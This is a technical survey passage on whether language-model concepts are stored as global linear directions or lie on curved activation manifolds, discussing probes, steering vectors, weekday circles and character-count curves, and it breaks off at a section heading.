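# Local linearity of concepts on curved activation manifolds

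## Activations, concept directions and tangent lines

A curve or surface is locally linear if a small enough piece of it is nearly flat. In research on language models, the term concerns activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes text. Many methods for reading or altering activations treat a concept, such as truthfulness or joy, as a single direction that has the same meaning everywhere in activation space. On a rival account, the activations for a concept lie on a curved surface, and a direction is only a tangent to that surface, accurate near the examples used to fit it and less accurate further away. Which account is right determines how far people can trust a direction when they use it to monitor a model or change its behaviour.

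### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). The activation h at a given layer and token position is a vector of d numbers, or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space.

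*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how h changes from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies h by matrices to extract the information it works on, then adds its output back to h. At any depth, h is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper calls this sum the residual stream and likens it to a communication channel, because the layers pass information to one another through it and it does no processing itself. In small models d may be in the hundreds, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands.

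This additive structure is one reason to look for directions in the stream, since a vector added from outside enters the computation in the same way as a layer's own output. There is little reason to expect an individual coordinate, such as the 17th number in h, to represent anything in particular, because one could rotate the whole space, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. This description omits one non-linear step. Before a layer reads h, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides h by its root mean square so that only its direction affects the layer.

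### Finding a direction and using it

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to compare averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote true and false statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", ran a model on each, and recorded the activation at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. If μ⁺ is the mean activation over the true statements and μ⁻ the mean over the false ones, the difference-of-means vector is

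v = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

A second way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes h as input. The usual choice is logistic regression, which fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here w·h is the dot product, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The two methods can give different directions from the same data. Suppose the statements also vary in another way, such as topic, and the model stores topic along a direction not quite perpendicular to the truth direction. As Marks and Tegmark explain, the classifier tilts w to cancel the interference from topic, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction. In their experiments, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but intervening with the difference of means changed the model's outputs more. *Inference-Time Intervention*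 (2023) similarly warns that the direction most correlated with truth may well not be the one that causes truthful text.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to distinguish a difference of means from a probe. A difference of means, v, is a displacement in activation space, while a probe, w, takes in an activation, h, and returns a number. If one axis of the space is stretched by a factor of ten, displacements along it become ten times longer, but the probe's weight on it must shrink to a tenth to keep the readings the same. More generally, when h becomes Ah, v becomes Av and w becomes A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w). Software stores both v and w as d numbers, which hides the difference. A researcher must choose how to measure lengths and angles in activation space before using one as the other.

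Reading a concept means computing w·h, or v·h, and seeing whether the result is high or low. Steering means changing the activation while the model runs:

h ← h + αv.

The coefficient α sets the steering strength (*VIAS*, 2026), and the later layers then process the altered activation. Methods for computing v differ mostly in detail. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several: Activation Addition subtracts the activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts, Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, and Inference-Time Intervention works on individual attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) instead of the full residual stream. The same direction can be used for both reading and steering. *Persona vectors*, for example, describes directions for evil, sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate, and uses them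 to monitor and control a model's personality.

These ideas rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formalized it in two ways and proved that one connects to probing and the other to steering. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that writers mean different things by it. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, while the weak form covers only some. Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a linear probe can recover a concept from whether the model uses that representation to produce its output. Steering with a fixed v further requires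 that the same v work from every starting point h and at every α used, which the hypothesis as stated above does not establish.

### Surfaces, tangents and Jacobians

A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, like the surface of the Earth, where a flat street map works well even though the planet is round. The surface sits in three-dimensional space but is itself two-dimensional, because two numbers, latitude and longitude, specify any place on it. A bent wire is a one-dimensional manifold, since the distance along the wire is enough to specify a point.

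The activation manifold is the surface near which a model's activations on natural text lie. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) hypothesizes that the activations at each layer lie on a smooth surface whose dimension k is far smaller than d. Mabrok estimates that k is 1 to 3% of d in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The hypothesis seems more plausible for some layers than for others. Mabrok cites earlier statistical tests in which the raw token vectors, before any layer has acted on them, did not fit a manifold.

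The tangent space at a point is the flat space that touches the surface there and matches it best. For a wire it is the tangent line, and for the Earth it is the floor of a level room, extended in all directions. Curvature measures how quickly the tangent turns as one moves along a curve. On a circle of radius R it is 1/R everywhere, so a large circle curves gently. A geodesic is a shortest path that stays on the surface, like an airliner's great-circle route between two cities, whereas a straight line between them would pass through the Earth. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of a geodesic on a fitted curve by adding up many short straight steps.

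The Jacobian is the derivative for maps that take several numbers to several numbers. It is the matrix J of all the first derivatives, and it gives the best linear approximation near a point:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

For a smooth map, the error shrinks roughly with the square of δ, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. If a function Φ maps k coordinates on the manifold to an activation, the columns of its Jacobian span the tangent space. The Jacobian of F, the rest of the network from some layer onwards, describes how the later layers respond to a small change in h.

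### What "locally linear" can mean

Calling a concept "locally linear" can describe the surface of natural activations, the later layers, or the concept's value. Any of these properties can hold where the others are of no use.

The surface is locally linear at h if it has a tangent space there. The fitting method often guarantees this. Wurgaft and colleagues average all activations that share an answer, such as Wednesday, to get a centroid for each value of the concept, then fit a cubic spline through the centroids. This smooth curve has a tangent at every point, regardless of how the model behaves. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the stretches between the weekday centroids of Llama-3.1-8B encode anything. One possibility was time of day, with late Monday lying towards Tuesday. They gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday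 at around" and moved the activation along the curve, up to halfway to the neighbouring day. The predicted time shifted by less than 0.02 hours, so the curve's tangent at Wednesday is useless for changing the time of day. A push of the same size out of the weekday plane made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its direction.

If F, the map through the later layers, is smooth, it has a Jacobian at every activation, including activations that no text would ever produce, and small enough changes always have nearly linear effects. How small they must be, and whether this is the same for different prompts, has to be measured. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) computes each layer's local map separately for each prompt. It first runs the unperturbed model on the prompt, then holds the activations of all other tokens fixed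 and varies only the last token's. On the weekday curve, the Jacobian changes a good deal over short distances. Gupta and colleagues computed it from layer 2 to layer 28 at many points in the weekday plane and found that its overall size dips at each of the seven days and rises in between. Equal steps around the curve therefore change the output less near a day than between days. A Jacobian computed near one day is accurate there but badly underestimates how much the output changes on the way to the next.

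The concept's value can also be locally linear. Let c(h) be a number that says how strongly the concept is present, for instance the probability of a joyful next word. If c is smooth it has a gradient ∇c(h), the list of its derivatives with respect to the d numbers in h, and

c(h + δ) ≈ c(h) + ∇c(h)·δ.

If c is w·h + b, the gradient is w at every point, so one direction works for the whole space. For any other smooth c, the gradient varies from point to point. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) estimated each concept's gradient, its locally best direction, at each position and layer in eight neutral contexts. A direction kept only 10 to 40% of its alignment with the concept when carried over to another context. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular across contexts. They grew more alike in later layers, but for most models their cosine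 similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.2.

Yao and colleagues describe a gradient as a measuring instrument and a tangent vector as a displacement. The two need not align. The gradient is computed over all d dimensions, so it may point directly off the surface, towards activations that raise c but do not resemble natural ones.

A concept can even be readable along one fixed direction over its whole range while its surface bends sharply. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. A linear probe recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Yet the average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. Someone who looked only at the probe would conclude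 that the model stores the count along a line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for numerical tasks, where the mean of the model's output distribution can be decoded locally, but a purely linear account of the concept is often inadequate.

### A tangent step on the weekday circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found, for example, that the days of the week are arranged in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In an idealized version, the seven centroids are evenly spaced on a circle of radius R, so neighbours are about 51.4 degrees apart. We can then take a step of length s from Monday along the tangent, in the direction of Tuesday.

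The tangent is at right angles to the radius, so by Pythagoras the new point lies at a distance √(R² + s²) from the centre. It has left the circle by

√(R² + s²) − R ≈ s²/2R when s is small.

The angle turned, seen from the centre, is arctan(s/R).

| Step s | Angle turned | Distance outside the circle | Estimate s²/2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1R | 5.7° | 0.005R | 0.005R |
| 0.25R | 14.0° | 0.031R | 0.031R |
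| 0.5R | 26.6° | 0.118R | 0.125R |
| 1R | 45.0° | 0.414R | 0.500R |
| 1.25R | 51.4° | 0.60R | 0.79R |
| 2R | 63.4° | 1.236R | 2.000R |

A step of 0.1R turns the activation by nearly 6 degrees and leaves it only 0.5% of R outside the circle. Reaching Tuesday's angle takes a step of s = 1.25R, which leaves the activation 0.60R outside. The range of validity, the distance over which the approximation stays within a stated error, follows from the same formula. With an allowed error of 5% of the radius, s can be at most 0.32R, which turns the activation about a third of the way to Tuesday's angle. Since the error grows with the square of the step, quadrupling the allowed error only about doubles the allowed step. No coefficient on Monday's tangent leads to Wednesday, which is at 102.9 degrees, because the angle stays below 90 degrees however long the step.

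A difference of means is generally not a tangent. On the idealized circle, the vector from Monday's centroid to Tuesday's is a chord 0.87R long, 25.7 degrees off Monday's tangent. Adding it to Monday's centroid with α = 1 gives exactly Tuesday's centroid, and the halfway point is 0.10R inside the circle. Adding the same vector to Tuesday's centroid gives a point 0.58R outside the circle and only 29.6 degrees further on, a little over half the angle needed to reach Wednesday. The same method gives a different direction for Monday when the contrast examples come from all six other days. Monday's mean minus the mean for those days points straight outwards from the centre through Monday, perpendicular to the tangent, so adding it to Monday's centroid leaves the angle unchanged.

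Weekdays are less evenly spaced in a real model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44.3 to 59.8 degrees between neighbouring centroids. In excerpts of natural web text, neighbours were 0.90 radii apart, close to the ideal 0.87, and the activations for any one weekday were typically 0.65 radii from their mean in the weekday plane. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. When the experimenters swapped each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. An overshoot of 0.60R is slightly smaller than the original scatter, but about 2.6 times the scatter that remains after the shared shift is removed.

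In the same experiment, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them, so a point on the circle halfway between Monday and Tuesday may still be far from any activation the model produces on natural text. An activation's distance from the centre also partly reflects how certain the prompt is about the day. When prompts expressed doubt between two days ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves"), the activations mostly moved inwards along the line through one of the days, and at an even split they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt was certain. Distance to a fitted circle is therefore only a rough guide to whether an activation is natural. The formula above describes only the geometry, and the model's response still has to be measured.

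### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about the size of R. Defenders of global directions expect the surface to be so nearly flat for most concepts that s²/2R stays negligible at any useful steering strength. Those who favour curves think R is often comparable to the distance between neighbouring values of a concept, as it is for weekdays. A third view is that the curvature comes from normalization and has little to do with particular concepts. In this view, activations lie near a sphere around the origin, and R is the length of the activation. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026) divides activation space into many regions, each with its own centroid and local directions.

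Every smooth surface has tangents, so the claim that concepts are locally linear may be untestable unless it specifies how near "local" is. The other disputes are easier to test. Steering tends to break down as α grows, but it is not clear that leaving the surface is the cause. If it is, steering along the curve should work better than steering in a straight line, although the empty arcs between the weekdays give some reason to doubt this. A global direction should also work on inputs unlike those used to fit it, whereas a tangent may point the wrong way for them.

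## The case that concept directions hold everywhere

The best argument for global directions starts from the last step of a language model, which turns an activation into probabilities. Let λ be the activation at the last token after the final layer and the final normalization. Each word y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector γ(y), and the model computes

P(y | context) ∝ exp(λ·γ(y)).

When we compare two words, the constant of proportionality cancels:

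log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds. It is zero when the words are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The equation is exact for every λ, so the gradient of the log-odds is the same everywhere. A direction at this point in the network is therefore valid everywhere, whether the activations lie on a plane, a sphere or a tangled curve.

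### One direction for many word pairs

The equation gives a direction for each pair of words, but a concept has many pairs. Park and colleagues define a concept such as male⇒female by its counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as (king, queen), (man, woman) and (actor, actress). The concept W has a linear representation if the differences for all its pairs, such as γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man), are positive multiples of a single vector γ_W. The log-odds for any pair are then aλ·γ_W, where the positive number a depends on the pair, so γ_W serves as a probe for all of them. A trained probe may also pick up correlations. For example, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could pick that up too, but γ_W for French would not include it.

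Steering needs a vector to add to λ, and Park and colleagues define it by pairs of contexts. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," give different odds for gender but the same odds for any concept Z that can vary independently of gender, such as the language of the next word. Suppose all such context differences are positive multiples of one vector λ_W. It follows that λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0. Replacing λ with λ + cλ_W therefore changes the log-odds for W to

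aλ·γ_W + ca(λ_W·γ_W),

which rises in a straight line as c grows, and leaves the log-odds for Z as they were. This holds from any starting point and for any c, which is as much as a defender of global directions could ask for.

The probe γ_W and the displacement λ_W are still different vectors. Park and colleagues connect them by choosing a measure of angles in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimate this measure from the covariance matrix of the word vectors, Cov(γ), which gives λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. A list of word pairs is then enough to compute both a probe and a steering vector.

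They tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For each word pair, they computed the concept direction from the other pairs and checked whether the omitted pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the omitted pairs aligned with that direction much better than random word pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as (bus, seats). In the steering test, adding 0.1λ_W for male⇒female after "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "Queen". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" never ranked above second, and "woman" ranked first at the two largest steering strengths. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the odds between two words but not whether either is the most likely word in the vocabulary.

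Park and colleagues also found that unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, disputes it, and Lee and colleagues point out that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions. The test with omitted pairs avoids this problem, because random vectors would not point in similar directions.

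The definition applies only to concepts that have two values and pairs of single-token words differing only in that concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no such pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a direction can encode only a binary concept. It extends the theory by giving a feature such as "is an animal" its own vector and representing a category with several members as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with corners.

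### Why training might produce parallel differences

Park and colleagues' theorems assume that the differences are parallel. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of language to give two reasons why they might be parallel. In this model, a list of yes-or-no concepts fully describes each possible next word. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so both "king" and "queen" can follow.

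The first reason is that log-odds may match across pairs. Suppose that whenever the context leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the overall odds of male against female, and likewise for "man" against "woman". Both pairs then have the same log-odds in each of these contexts, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

λ·[(γ(king) − γ(queen)) − (γ(man) − γ(woman))] = 0.

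The two differences are therefore identical within the space spanned by the activations of all these contexts, though they may differ in directions perpendicular to it. The condition holds if all concepts are statistically independent, but that is a strong assumption for real text, where gender is correlated with occupation, for example.

The second reason does not need this assumption. If the context settles that the next word is female, the probability of "king" should be zero. The exponential formula can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the product of λ with γ(queen) − γ(king). Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training. Let Δ be the difference for one word pair, and let f₁ and f₀ be the activations for contexts that settle the concept as female and male. With f₁ and f₀ fixed, gradient descent reduces

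exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀).

This amounts to training a classifier on two examples, and gradient descent is known to converge on the direction that separates them by the widest margin. Since f₁ and f₀ are the same for every word pair, the differences within the pairs all end up pointing the same way. If the context activations are also trained, starting from perpendicular vectors of equal length, f₁ − f₀ converges on that same direction, so the probe and the steering vector coincide.

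In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them, Jiang and colleagues found average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more, both within each kind of difference and between the two kinds. The cosines were lower in LLaMA-2 7B, but the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences still aligned better with the matching word pairs than with unrelated ones.

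*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that produce the same output distribution or in none. If those conditions apply to real models, linearity is not a chance result of one training run.

Jiang and colleagues assume that every concept is yes-or-no. This limits what their result shows about curvature, because two values always lie on a line. The result does show that this line points the same way whatever values the other concepts take, which a global direction requires. It does not cover concepts with more than two values, such as the day of the week.

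### Earlier layers

All these theorems concern λ, but people usually steer the residual stream much earlier. The guarantee is weaker even for h, the activation just before a final RMSNorm. The log-odds between two words are then a linear function of h divided by the root mean square of h. The activations at which the words are equally likely still form a flat boundary, but adding αv to h changes the log-odds in proportion to α only while α is small.

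For earlier layers, the argument is that features stored along directions are easier for the next layer to use. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix before applying anything non-linear, so a single neuron can pick out such a feature, while one stored in a more complicated way would take several steps to extract. The experiments fit this fairly well. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probing and steering work best in the middle layers, including one on truthfulness, refusal and four other behaviours where the best layer was the 15th of 28. But no theorem explains why the middle layers do better than the last one, and Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem. The non-linear representations in their survey also appeared most often in the last layer, which does not fit the theory well.

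### A circle lies in a flat plane

Sometimes a representation looks non-linear only because researchers probe for the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model that plays the board game Othello. Probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes that classified them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

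Defenders of global directions can make the same argument about the weekday circle. The two coordinates in the circle's plane, R cos θ and R sin θ, are linear functions of the activation, although the angle θ is not. Two fixed probes can read these coordinates anywhere on the circle, and together the coordinates determine the day. One probe is enough to detect a particular day. On an idealized circle with R = 1 and its centre at zero, a probe that points towards Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday.

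Calculations on the circle can also be linear. A single 2 × 2 matrix, which rotates the plane by 102.9 degrees, moves any day two days ahead. The model seems to use this plane, because when Engels and colleagues moved the activation along the circle during modular addition, such as counting forward from a weekday, the output changed predictably. A curved set of activations is therefore compatible with a linear code.

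Chris Olah takes this position in "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah argues that the usual definition of a linear representation combines two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and that the second matters much more. Linearity here means that the vectors of features add when several are present, and that a feature's vector gets longer as the feature becomes more intense. A feature can meet both conditions and still occupy a plane or a larger subspace. Olah expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if features turn out to be multidimensional, but expects researchers to go "back to the drawing board" if features don't add and scale this way.

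The scaling rule restricts what shapes are possible. Each point on the surface lies on a ray from zero, or from some other fixed origin, and moving along the ray changes the intensity but not the meaning, so a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. Gupta and colleagues found that doubt about the day moves activations inwards, mostly along the line through one of the days, which fits this quite well.

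Each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so a probe for one chosen meaning still has a fixed direction. Olah suggests deciding whether to treat the rays as one continuous feature by looking for meaningful points between them, such as a point for midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues tested times of day in Llama-3.1-8B and found no such effect, so the weekdays there look more like seven directions that happen to share a plane.

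### Storing a feature and reading it

Olah considered requiring that features also be readable by a linear function, but left this out of the definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that it is a substantial extra requirement. They call a set of m features linearly represented if the activation is a sum

h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its fixed representation vector. The features are linearly accessible if each also has a fixed probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

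The two properties require different numbers of dimensions. Suppose at most k of the m features are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, classical results on compressed sensing show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m are enough and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. With a million features, ten of them active, and all constant factors set to 1, these formulas give about 115 dimensions for general decoding and between 500 and 1,400 for linear decoding. With a hundred active, they give about 920 for general decoding and between 20,000 and 138,000 for linear decoding. The true constants could change these numbers a great deal, so the numbers only illustrate how fast each requirement grows.

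The square comes from interference. The probe for feature i reads

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other active features.

If up to k terms can add up in the same direction, each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ must be below about ε/k. Fitting m vectors into a space with overlaps no larger than μ takes about (log m)/μ² dimensions, so setting μ = ε/k gives k²(log m)/ε². Giving the probe a bias and an activation function, like a neuron's, does not improve the lower bound.

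This mostly supports the global view. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of m, so a linear code can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions, provided that few are active at once. However, a feature's probe and representation vectors can be nearly perpendicular to each other, and the representation vectors of different features can be nearly parallel, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. A direction that reads a concept perfectly may therefore work poorly when added to the activations. Garg and colleagues leave open the question of when a non-linear representation can be read linearly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is an example, since a linear probe can read it even though the activations lie on a curve.

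### What a single direction cannot do

A feature that fills a plane has no single direction to add, which Yao and colleagues accept for days and months. Suppose we want a vector for "one day later". The counterfactual pairs are (Monday, Tuesday), (Tuesday, Wednesday) and so on, and on the idealized circle their differences point in seven different directions. These differences sum to zero because they lead once around the circle, so the difference of means over all seven pairs is the zero vector.

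"Make it Wednesday" has a direction, from the centre of the circle towards Wednesday, but the amount to add depends on the starting day. Starting from Monday, adding a vector of length R in that direction gives an activation at exactly Tuesday's angle, and Wednesday becomes the nearest day only when the vector's length reaches about 2.25R. Replacing the activation's component in the plane with Wednesday's coordinates is more reliable because it works from any day. This is still linear algebra, but it requires knowing the whole plane and Wednesday's position in it.

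The reply that a curve lies in a flat subspace also gets weaker as the curve bends through more dimensions. Any n points fit in a flat space of at most n − 1 dimensions, so the reply always holds, and its strength depends on how many dimensions the subspace needs. If a model placed 150 character counts evenly on one circle, neighbouring counts would be 2.4 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, and a little noise would make them indistinguishable. The model could separate them by adding circles in other planes, with the counts going round the second circle twice, the third three times, and so on. With twenty circles of equal size, which take up 40 dimensions, the similarity between neighbours falls to 0.88.

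Olah expects something like this in real models, and warns that the small components researchers are tempted to dismiss as noise may distinguish nearby values. The count in this example is still a single number, so its activations trace a one-dimensional curve through the 40-dimensional subspace. Nearly all of the subspace is empty, so knowing the subspace helps little in finding the curve.

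## The case that concepts lie on curves and directions are tangents to them

On the rival view, each value of a continuous or ordered concept, such as the time of year or a temperature, is a point on a curve or surface, and researchers should describe that curve or surface itself. Mabrok defines a semantic tangent vector at an activation h as an infinitesimal change in meaning at h. The definition doesn't guarantee that the same vector is meaningful at another activation.

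### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle through a general search for features that don't split into simpler ones. They started from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For GPT-2, they sorted similar dictionary directions into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and tested whether the resulting points split into simpler features. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation separates it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28 on this test, and at layer 7 the values in each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months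 at layer 8.

A model's activations could contain a circle that the model doesn't use, so Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They fitted a circle within the activations' five leading principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most). They then moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they moved activations in Mistral 7B to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mostly on the point's angle.

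GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly. Gupta and colleagues cite later work in which Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition. A circle in the activations is therefore not enough to show how a model computes its answer.

The evidence that the weekday circle is continuous is weaker still. Engels and colleagues added "very early" or "very late" before "on Monday" and found that activations in Mistral 7B shifted towards Sunday or Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

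### The rippled curve for character counts

Character counts are a better test because there are 150 closely spaced values, so a curve through them is less likely to be an artifact of interpolation. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are already in the line, although its input does not state token lengths. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count.

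In the first three principal components, the averages trace something like a helix, and in the next three, a more complicated twist. The cosine similarity between two counts is high for neighbours, drops below zero as the gap widens, and then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and describe the curve as rippled.

They also changed the count. One prompt stopped 42 characters into a line, where the model had to choose between the word "aluminum" and a line break. They replaced h with

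h − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation for count c, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Restricting the change to the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The vector μ_c − μ₄₂ depends on both the starting count and the target, so this experiment supports the curve without supplying a general direction for "more characters".

Other papers report evidence of similar shapes. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports position features in open models with hill-shaped responses that peak over a limited range. A curve would produce such responses, but so would a set of separate detectors. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found curved shapes for age and temperature. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped sheet,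 with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. The paper also finds that sparse autoencoders tend to fragment such shapes.

### Why a model might bend a number line

A straight line has trouble representing many values that the model must tell apart. If counts are evenly spaced along a ray from zero, the activation for 150 is 150 times as long as the one for 1, and normalization makes all points on the ray identical. Points on a line that misses zero stay distinct after normalization, but their directions from zero span at most 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues argue that bending the line through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable and all activations about the same length.

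Curvature also makes some comparisons easier. To detect the end of a line, an attention head uses a dot product to compare the current count with the line's width. If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would multiply them, and the result would not peak when they matched. If the counts and widths lie on two curves instead, the head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product peak just before the line runs out. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. The cosine similarity between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but close to 1 after the head's matrices acted on them.

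*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) generalizes this. An arc is enough if later layers only need to read a value z with a linear map. If they also need z², z³ and so on, the model can give each power its own dimension, and the activations follow a curve that bends through all those dimensions.

How much a curve bends should depend on how many values the model has to separate. Gurnee and colleagues plotted averages from late in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word, each from 1 to 15, and the two curves bent only moderately. The curves lay in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary could separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

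### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues define a feature broadly enough to cover all these shapes. A feature is a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the distance could be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year. A function φ assigns each value z a point φ(z) on the unit sphere in activation space. If φ is continuous and never sends two values to the same point, the activations have the same topology as the concept, so a cycle becomes a loop and an interval becomes a curve with two ends.

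Topology leaves open how far apart the values are. Modell and colleagues therefore add the assumption that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²),

where g is smooth and decreasing at zero. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1,

|φ(z) − φ(z′)|² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

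Each short step through the concept thus becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long in activation space. Adding up these steps gives their theorem that the length of any path along the curve equals this constant times the length of the matching path through the concept. Cosine similarity between distant values need not follow any such rule. The theorem also fixes the tangent's length but not its direction, so a direction fitted at one value can be useless at another even when distances along the curve are exactly proportional to distances in the concept.

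To test the theorem, they estimated distances along the curve by adding up the steps between neighbouring points. In layer 7 of GPT-2-small, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2, but they did not fit differences in plain years. On the logarithmic scale, a year at the end of the century takes up about six times as much of the curve as one at the start. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation was 0.97, and the fit for colours was weaker.

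These tests leave a good deal of freedom in how to fit the data. Modell and colleagues introduced the logarithm after the plain distance failed, and the text embeddings fitted simple distances only after projection onto a few principal components. The remaining components often had clear structure, which suggests that the distance the model represents is richer than the one they tested.

### Deriving the circle from word statistics

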